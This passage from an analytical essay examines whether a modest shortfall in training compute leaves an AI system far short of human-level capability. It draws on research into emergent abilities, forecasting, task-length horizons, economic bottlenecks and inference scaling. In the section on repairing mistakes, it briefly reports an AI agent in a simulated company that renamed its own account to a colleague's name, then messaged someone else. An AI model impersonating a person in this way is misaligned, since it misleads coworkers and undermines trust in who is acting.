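| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3's developers suspected that it failed the word-meaning task because of the network's design, or because it learned only by predicting the next word. They suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with about eight times as much compute and no major change of design, so the main obstacle had been too little compute.

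These results are little help in predicting what a laboratory with half the compute could do, because the models were too far apart in size. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters used about a thirteenth of the compute of the one with 175 billion. The ability to add five-digit numbers could have appeared anywhere between them, gradually or all at once.

### How a test can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. An exact-match test gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*ᴸ. Here is an invented example with five-digit answers:

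| Relative compute | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |
| 100 | 80% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 77% |

The share of correct digits rises by 15 to 20 points at each step, while the share of correct answers barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A short test makes that rise look even more sudden. With 50 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and seem to have no ability.

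Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% gets no credit for the question, while a slightly better model that reverses those probabilities gets full credit.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on four models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. Even the smallest model beat chance when they used exact match, which credits only fully correct answers, but asked many more questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly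 by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that prediction error was already falling for small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought exact-match scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't account for improvement in the intermediate steps of an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

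Even where the critique is right, it doesn't make the capability gap smaller. In the invented example, taking away nine-tenths of the largest model's compute cuts its correct answers from 77% to 33%, and an accountant's client needs the whole sum to be right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety paper, makes the related point that people usually care about the harsh score, and that researchers may find the smooth one only after they have seen the jump. The critique therefore gives more reason to doubt that the rise is surprising than to doubt that it is steep.

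### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Some jumps in performance remain even when the scoring is continuous. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of data. Models with the same prediction error performed about equally well, whatever their size.

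On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their error fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on these four. For the two sets of exam questions among them, the team also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This continuous score began to rise at about the same error level.

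A laboratory can't avoid such a threshold by choosing a different balance between model size and data, because less compute means a higher error either way. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. A model just past it is barely better than guessing, so a laboratory that falls just short has lost very little. A laboratory with half the compute would be far behind only if the ability rose steeply after it appeared.

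Network design can create a threshold that no choice of score would remove. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a Transformer can't solve a certain retrieval problem unless it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages that text passes through in turn. However, a laboratory with half the compute could keep the same number of layers and make each one narrower, so a minimum number of layers is not necessarily a minimum amount of compute.

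### Identical models that turn out differently

Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes could partly be luck. To check this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

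At many sizes, some models could do the longer sums and the rest mostly failed. As size increased, the typical model went abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually. The exception was at the bottom of the range, where no two-layer model could do the longer sums but some three-layer models could.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team took two existing ones, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced part of each with random numbers. They made 80 versions of each model this way for each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, then continued training them on that mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's versions split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at least 25%, the score for guessing. All versions of the larger model scored around 25% or above. The smaller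 model's versions also split when measured with a continuous score.

If large models behave this way, halving the compute lowers the chance of acquiring a skill. If that chance fell from 90% to 70%, most half-compute systems would still have the skill, and one would occasionally have it when the full-compute system did not. Researchers who did only one run at each compute level could easily mistake bad luck for a strong effect of compute. But a frontier model trains on far more varied data than these toy models did, and nobody has trained one from 200 seeds, so it's unclear how much luck matters at that scale.

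### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

If developers can forecast an ability from smaller models, its arrival won't surprise them, even if it comes quickly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues tried this at Apple with 130 training runs and 12 well-known tests. They fitted a simple curve relating each test score to compute, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

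That is accurate enough to forecast how a full-sized model will perform from one with half the compute, at least on these tests. But the team left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those scores were too noisy. The curve therefore can't predict an ability that none of the smaller models has begun to show. The largest runs used only about an eighth of the compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

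*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in Gadre's study but improved steadily in another study that used some of the same training data.

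The two results are compatible, because Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and a dozen popular tests, while the re-analysis covered many more tasks and several bodies of training text. Some of the irregularity is also noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks and finds larger errors on tasks where the model's score fluctuates more near the end of training. These fluctuations limit how accurate any forecast can reliably be.

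*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast scores from the past results of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network is more flexible than the curve because it doesn't assume that every task improves in the same way, which is useful if scores on some tasks plateau or get worse.

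Abilities that no existing model has are the hardest to predict. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way to get some warning of them (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). They fine-tuned weak models, giving them a little extra training on the task in question, and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than before. With more examples, it appeared in still weaker models. They extended this trend back to almost no examples to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability.

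They tried this on four tests with OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their estimates were within 0.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the point where the ability actually appeared, and often much closer. In some cases they could predict an ability from models trained with a quarter of the compute that the ability needed.

An error of 0.1 nats may still correspond to a large difference in compute. If the reducible error at that point were half a nat, 0.1 nats would be a fifth of it, and the Chinchilla exponent implies that a model would need more than three times the compute to make up the difference. So a developer could expect an ability to appear without knowing whether it would take half of the planned compute or the full amount.

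The same experiments suggest that a laboratory with half the compute could recover some of the abilities it lacks through a little extra training, if such training brings out abilities early. The laboratory would need to know which tasks matter and have examples of them.

### Why many small jumps can make a smooth curve

Overall capability can grow gradually even if each ability appears suddenly. Suppose that paid work requires 1,000 equally valuable skills, and that each appears all at once at its own amount of compute. If those amounts are spread randomly and evenly on a logarithmic scale over the last four orders of magnitude before HLMI, each doubling of compute adds about 75 skills, usually between 60 and 90. A system with half the compute needed for HLMI would have about 925 of the skills, and one with a tenth would have about 750.

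This changes if many of the skills depend on the same ability. Suppose that 400 of them also require an ability that appears somewhere between half and all of the required compute. The system with half would then lack those 400 and about 45 of the others, leaving it with about 555. The system with a tenth would have 450. The last doubling of compute would add more than four times as many skills as the increase from a tenth to a half.

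The evidence so far mostly fits independent jumps. Only 18 of the 46 tasks in Gadre's study improved predictably. But Shah and colleagues report that Gadre's team predicted the *average* error over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the predicted model's compute. Shah and colleagues also cite Ruan and colleagues, who analysed eight standard tests and found one common factor, something like general competence, that rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute.

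Forecasts of average scores aren't always accurate. In another study that Shah and colleagues cite, predictions of overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU were off by up to 20 points for a tenfold increase in compute. An error of that size could hide a fairly large general jump in ability.

Shah and colleagues searched for tasks on which a model went straight from chance to over 90%, and found only a few. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers had chosen because it was difficult for language models. Both jumps involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more, so neither shows what a twofold increase can do.

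They also give a theoretical reason to expect smooth progress. AI research divides into many subproblems, and after a breakthrough in one, the others usually still limit progress. If several subproblems are alternative routes to the same goal, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so a jump in one matters less.

The first half of this argument gets weaker close to HLMI. Fixing one of ten serious weaknesses leaves nine others, but fixing the last one lets the system do all the work that weakness had prevented. The argument is therefore most reassuring about early progress, whereas the question about a small shortage of compute concerns systems already close to HLMI.

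### What could make many abilities appear together

MMLU's questions cover 57 subjects, but a model can't score on any of them until it learns to reply with one of the permitted options. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump in MMLU scores to this shared requirement. In their experiment, the versions of Qwen that scored near zero had failed to learn the format, whatever they knew about history or law. Once MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the training data, all 80 versions of the smaller model could answer in the right form.

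Scores on Du's four late-starting tests all rose above chance at the same prediction error. This is weaker evidence than four independent tests would give, because one test is a translation of another and the other two are both multiple-choice exams. They are closer to two independent cases, whose thresholds could coincide by chance.

Shah and colleagues consider coherent reasoning the most plausible candidate for a future sudden jump in ability. A system might need a certain level of coherence to do many kinds of work, and could become capable of all of them at about the same time once it reached that level. They compare this with getting a model to write out its reasoning, which improves results only in sufficiently large models.

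Wei's cases seem to support the comparison. Seven techniques, including several forms of written-out reasoning and training models to follow instructions, began to help when training compute reached between 1.3 × 10²³ and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That range is narrow, but the evidence comes from only four models, and most of the techniques are variants of the same idea.

The point at which a technique starts to help is also a poor example of a jump. The score with the technique overtakes the score without it there, so the benefit starts at zero and grows as compute increases. Shah and colleagues say that average performance with written-out reasoning improves smoothly, and they conclude that thresholds of this kind will probably have little effect.

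As AI systems became able to stay coherent for longer, they would also become able to do different jobs at different times. A system that can keep track of a problem for an hour can answer a customer's complaint, but running a building project may require keeping track of it for a month. Many jobs would become possible at once only if this span suddenly grew from hours to months, or if most of the remaining jobs needed about the same span.

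Learning on the job is a more worrying candidate, because almost every occupation needs it. A new employee has to pick up the firm's procedures, remember corrections and get better at the work. A system that could do everything else might fail at thousands of jobs because it lacked this ability, and a modest improvement in it could make the system employable in most of them. The ability is especially important under MTAIR's definition of HLMI, since a system can qualify by learning tasks quickly.

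Learning on the job may need new software, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. A laboratory short only of hardware would have that software, but it might not work at half the scale. The experiments above don't show whether it would, because they test models on short questions, and the models don't learn anything from one week to the next. Even a partial ability might be useful, since a system that needs fifty corrections where a person needs five can still learn a job that rarely changes.

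### How to recognise a general jump

A developer could look for a general jump with the same kind of experiment that would measure the slope *s*, but the models would need to be close together in compute, ideally no more than a factor of two apart. Shah and colleagues point out that smooth progress can look sudden when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude. The developer would also need to train each of the smaller sizes with several seeds, and some of the paid tasks should require the system to learn over days or weeks.

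In a general jump, scores on most of the paid tasks would improve far more than predicted between the same two neighbouring models. If the forecast average were 60%, with a usual error of 2 points, and the next model averaged 85%, scattered jumps in individual skills would be a very unlikely explanation. If the model instead averaged 61% and three tasks had gone from 10% to 90%, the jumps would be limited to those tasks.

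The developer would then have to rule out a trivial shared cause, such as the answer format. Continuous scores should jump as well, and a little fine-tuning shouldn't bring the smaller model up to the larger one's level. If the gap remained after these checks, across tasks with little in common and with every seed, then doubling the compute would have made the system much more capable in general.

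## Whether a small loss of accuracy becomes a large loss of usefulness

Having too little compute could reduce an AI system's accuracy only slightly and still remove most of its economic value. Martin and Eth illustrate this with a deliberately cartoonish example in which ten times as much compute takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test, in line with the trend. The larger model can plan a year ahead and run companies, while the smaller one can plan only a day ahead and does little more than write news articles. Martin and Eth think economic value is the right measure of capability, and by that measure the smaller model is far behind despite its similar accuracy.

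### From 99% to 99.9%

The simplest way to get from accuracy to task length is to treat a task as a series of steps. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that a system completes half the time:

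*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, a model has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many, because mistakes are ten times as rare. If 69 steps make up a working day, the more accurate model can work for two weeks. A year of 250 working days is about 17,000 steps, which would require 99.996% accuracy.

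The example also assumes that ten times as much compute makes mistakes ten times as rare, which is a much larger improvement than fitted scaling laws predict. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's error takes about a million times as much compute. The Chinchilla exponent implies faster improvement. If mistakes at each step fell as fast as the reducible error in predicting text, ten times the compute would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.7%, and task length would rise from 69 steps to 98. A laboratory with half the compute needed for HLMI could then build a system that does tasks 90% as long as HLMI could, and one with a tenth could reach 71%. But nobody has shown that mistakes in work tasks fall at the same rate as mistakes in predicting text.

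### What would make the jump larger

Most mistakes at work aren't fatal. An accountant who enters a figure in the wrong column usually finds it when the totals don't match. Suppose the smaller model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs half of them, while the larger one makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and repairs 98%. Fatal mistakes fall from one in 200 steps to one in 50,000, so if the smaller model can work for a day before a fatal mistake, the larger one can work for about a year. Better repair contributes more to this 250-fold improvement (a factor of 25) than making fewer mistakes does (a factor of 10).

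A system that learns during a task could also do much longer tasks. If it understands the project better every day, its risk of failure per step falls over time. If the expected number of fatal mistakes grows only with the square root of the task's length, a system that makes mistakes a tenth as often can do tasks a hundred times as long.

Finally, a long project needs someone to decide what to do next. A system that can't break a year's work into manageable parts will fail at it, however accurately it does each part. If this ability appeared only with the last tenfold increase in compute, the resulting jump in usefulness could be any size. But a human manager could do the planning, and the smaller system could still do the rest of the work.

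### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

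Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though their first-turn scores were nearly the same. A short test would therefore hide much of the difference between a full-sized model and a smaller one. The team did not try to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely, as the researchers showed by putting wrong totals into the record of previous turns. Larger models coped better with a long record, but past mistakes still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. So having models reason before they answer, rather than making them larger, may already remedy one known reason that mistakes multiply.

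The team also tested how many numbers leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn while still being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would be right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini on 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would produce an 18-fold difference in task length. This is the effect Martin and Eth had in mind. But the companies trained these models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from compute.

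Repair is harder to study because it needs realistic tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 95 failed runs by AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. It also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

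In the 95 runs, the original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of them, the agents had evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, and in the rest the agents' responses did not remove the error. These figures make repair look worse than it is, because the sample contains only failures, and an AI model did the classification. They still give a rough upper limit on the gain from acting on such evidence. If using it had saved every run in which agents ignored it, failures would have fallen by 63%. With a constant risk per step, tasks could then have been 2.7 times as long, far short of the 25-fold gain from repair that MTAIR's example needs.

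### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a set of tasks and related each model's success rate to those times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times out of five. The leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

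Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a model with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon. The measured ratio is larger, and it is larger still for later models, according to figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

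| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by 6%. An employer who needed an 80% success rate would have seen little improvement.

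The widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be partly an artefact. METR (2026) tried counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few careless failures on trivial tasks had made the whole curve of success rate against task length shallower.

METR has also changed its measurements. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, so the table's first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In March, it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI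 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, has a larger range. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether the risk falls during a task

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his suggestion that the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant during a task. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis in which success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk implies. In that analysis, the expected number of fatal mistakes grows with task length to the power *k*, where *k* is about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people. A value below 1 would mean that the risk falls during a task, as it would if the system were learning.

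Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. As tasks get longer, models will fail most of the risky ones, and the remaining successes will come mainly from the less risky ones. The average success rate then falls slowly, as it would if models became less likely to fail as they worked.

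Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. Succeeding twice in a row is as unlikely as succeeding once at a task with double the risk, and Zhao used this to estimate how much longer a task has to be for its risk to double. If the risk per unit of length were constant, the task would have to be twice as long. For the median model in METR's newer data, it only has to be about 1.6 times as long, so risk grows faster than length.

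The value of *k* determines how much a tenfold fall in mistakes is worth, because it lengthens tasks by a factor of 10 to the power 1/*k*:

| Value of *k* | Gain in task length when mistakes are ten times as rare |
|---|---|
| 0.37 (people, from Ord) | 500-fold |
| 0.6 (AI, from Ord) | 46-fold |
| 1 (constant risk) | 10-fold |
| 1.5 (median AI, from Zhao) | 4.6-fold |

MTAIR's jump from a day to a year needs a *k* of about 0.4, but none of the models showed clear evidence of a value below 1. Zhao's estimates assume, among other things, that attempts at a task are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and the data can't confirm these assumptions. A *k* above 1 could also mean that longer tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture. Even so, the best current evidence is against MTAIR's larger jump.

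The evidence also suggests that a model's failures depend largely on the task rather than on luck. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A slightly weaker model may therefore stop succeeding at some tasks entirely, rather than become a little less reliable at all of them.

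### From horizons back to compute

Horizons give a rough idea of how much a shortage of compute matters if, as assumed for Epoch AI's index, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year and accounts for all the progress. If horizons double every seven months, halving the compute shortens them by a factor of 1.4, and cutting it to a tenth shortens them by a factor of 3. If they double every four months, the figure in Newsroom America, the factors are 1.8 and 6.6.

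Suppose a system with full compute would succeed at a task 80% of the time. On Opus 4.6's shallow curve, a system with half the compute would succeed 74–77% of the time, and one with a tenth of the compute would succeed 57–68% of the time. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steeper curve, the figures are 69–74% and 38–58%. Halving the compute would therefore lower the success rate by only 3–11 percentage points across the two curves.

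However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio persisted, a model that could do a year of programming could do only two and a half to six days of visual computer use. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes.

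### The cost of checking

An 80% success rate can be valuable or worthless, depending on how easily someone can spot the failures. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes ten minutes. If the person redoes every failed job, an AI that succeeds half the time cuts the human work to an average of 40 minutes per job. An 80% success rate cuts it to 22 minutes, and a 99% rate to just under 11.

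Going from 99% to 99.9% then saves only about 30 seconds, unless the employer is willing to stop checking at 99.9%, which would save the remaining ten minutes too. This is a threshold like the one AI Impacts illustrated with guns, and it could make a tiny difference in accuracy very valuable. But employers would reach it at different times, since a mistake in a restaurant menu does less harm than one in a prescription.

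### When the last tasks limit the rest

The strongest argument for a large loss of usefulness comes from economics. Suppose making anything requires a fixed mix of tasks. AI does 80% of the work for free, and the people who used to do that work move to the remaining 20%. Five times as many people then do each remaining task, so output can rise fivefold. If AI does 95% of the work, output can rise twentyfold. Once AI does everything, human labour no longer limits output, though chips, energy and materials still do.

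Few mixtures are completely fixed. Economists measure how easily more of one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for a fixed mixture. If AI does a share *a* of the work in unlimited quantities, the largest possible gain for σ below 1 is

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *a*)) ^ (1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Davidson uses functions of this family to simulate automation. The first two rows below use shares of work calculated from his best guess of the effective FLOP gap, assuming an even rise.

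| Share of work automated | Largest gain, fixed mixture | Largest gain, σ = 0.5 | Largest gain, σ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (a tenth of the compute) | 5-fold | 25-fold | No limit |
| 94% (half the compute) | 17-fold | 278-fold | No limit |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | No limit |
| 100% (HLMI) | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If the mix of tasks is fixed, a system that can do 94% of the work can do nearly as many tasks as HLMI but allows far less output. The limit on output rises steeply as the system approaches HLMI, but without a sudden jump. A system with 89% of the compute HLMI needs could do 99% of the work and allow a 100-fold gain in output. In practice, a laboratory might run out of chips long before it reached that limit.

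Assuming a fixed mixture of tasks overstates some of these gains and understates others. If many displaced accountants can't do the remaining jobs, output rises by much less than fivefold, and if none can, it doesn't rise at all. But firms can also redesign their work around what AI does well. A bank that can't automate its branches might close them and offer everything by phone. When tasks can replace one another this easily, a system that does 80% of the work already allows very large gains, and a system slightly short of HLMI is almost as useful as HLMI.

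Substitution is probably harder within a single product than across the economy. Extra diagnoses can't replace an operation, but consumers can buy more films and fewer haircuts. As automated products get cheaper, though, people tend to spend a larger share of their income on whatever still needs human labour. Davidson accounts for this shift, known as a Baumol effect, which makes the last few per cent of tasks more important than their present wages suggest.

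### Code written and software released

Software development offers a partial test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code had taken about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest had taken as long as before, writing code 2.8 times as fast would have increased releases by 30%. The result is therefore consistent with releases requiring tasks in nearly fixed proportions, but much of the extra code may instead have had little value, or firms may need more time to reorganise.

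AI agents also depend on people when they do research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed human help in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The amount of help matters more than how often agents need it. If an agent needs ten minutes of help with a six-hour task, it still saves 97% of a researcher's time, provided that the researcher can do something else in between.

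METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Newsroom America also reports a METR study from the same month suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the mix of tasks is fixed, the pace would double if half of the work were automated and took no time, so AI could have doubled the pace while still failing at tasks that depend on judgment.

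METR has also compared the costs of human and AI work in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models METR tested were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Beyond that, additional spending on human work achieved more. Small improvements were therefore much easier to automate than larger ones.

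### A test of usefulness

The experiment for measuring the slope *s* could also show why smaller models fail at long projects. Zhao suggests giving models the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts and deliberately inserted errors. This would show whether smaller models make more mistakes, repair fewer of them or fail to plan.

The laboratory should also measure how much human time each finished project needs, including checking and repairs. Suppose a project needs two hours of human time with a model that uses half the compute. If it needed one hour with the full-compute model, the smaller model would be half as useful wherever human time was the limit. If it needed only one minute, the last doubling of compute would have made each worker 120 times as productive.

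## Whether running a weaker model for longer makes up for less training

A laboratory that can't afford enough training compute can still spend more on running its model. The rule for a compute shortfall subtracts the capability recovered this way, *r*, from the loss. If *r* is large, a system with a tenth of the required training compute could do much of HLMI's work, though more slowly or at greater expense.

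### How a laboratory can get more from a model

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It writes out steps, finds some of its mistakes and tries other approaches. Each token (a word or part of a word) it writes requires another pass through the network, so ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times as much compute and time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that on some science and maths tests, a model without such reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size.

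Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 will succeed 99.4% of the time. The 100 attempts use 100 times as much compute as one, but with enough chips they can run at the same time and take no longer. A person or program then has to pick out the right answer.

Search uses the compute more selectively. A program explores possible next steps, uses the model to judge which look promising, and explores those further. AlphaZero does this before every move. The method needs a way to judge partial solutions, which is easier to find for a board game than for a lawsuit.

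Developers can also give the model tools, such as a calculator or a computer for running its own programs. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model sees and remembers. Improving the harness mainly takes engineers' time, and it can reduce the compute needed for each task.

Distillation, unlike the other methods, changes the model itself. Developers train a smaller model to imitate solutions that a strong model has written. The smaller model takes little compute to run on each task, but someone must first have trained the strong one.

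### Jones's board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He varied the board size, network size and length of training, and played the programs against one another about 700 million times. Ability rose smoothly with training compute. Over most of the range, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. On the same rating scale, a program with a tenth of its opponent's compute would win about one game in 19.

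Jones then varied how many positions the programs examined before each move. A program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it searched about 15 times as much. Jones had expected running a program to take much less compute than training it, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the program for all of them.

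Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended this work for Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They found that the amount of search needed to replace training depended on how well the programs already played. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training, while for strong programs 13 times as much search could replace a 40-fold increase. Programs close to perfect play needed plenty of both, and neither could replace the other.

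### Exchange rates for language models

For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. For tasks that involve reasoning in steps or that divide into easier parts, they thought a factor of 100 was possible with 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. Combining methods helps less than one might hope, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

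Ord estimated in October 2025 that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes about 1,000 times as much inference. He based this partly on Jones's results, although Jones's rate would give only 225 times as much.

Ord also looked at reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, using two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that compute for reinforcement learning has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as compute for inference to produce the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would then take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He thinks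 most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes extra compute on every task.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with much of this but calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and each chart has only a few points. In a separate, much smaller experiment, one reinforcement-learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in compute. The slope that Ord read off the charts may therefore describe only OpenAI's methods at the time.

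The table shows how much extra inference a laboratory would need under each estimate. Where a source gives only one rate, the other columns use that rate for larger and smaller shortfalls, on the assumption that it stays constant.

| Estimate | Half the training compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 2.3 times | 15 times | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, language tasks | 2–4 times | 10–100 times | 100–1,000 times (reasoning tasks) |
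| Ord, language models | 2.8 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
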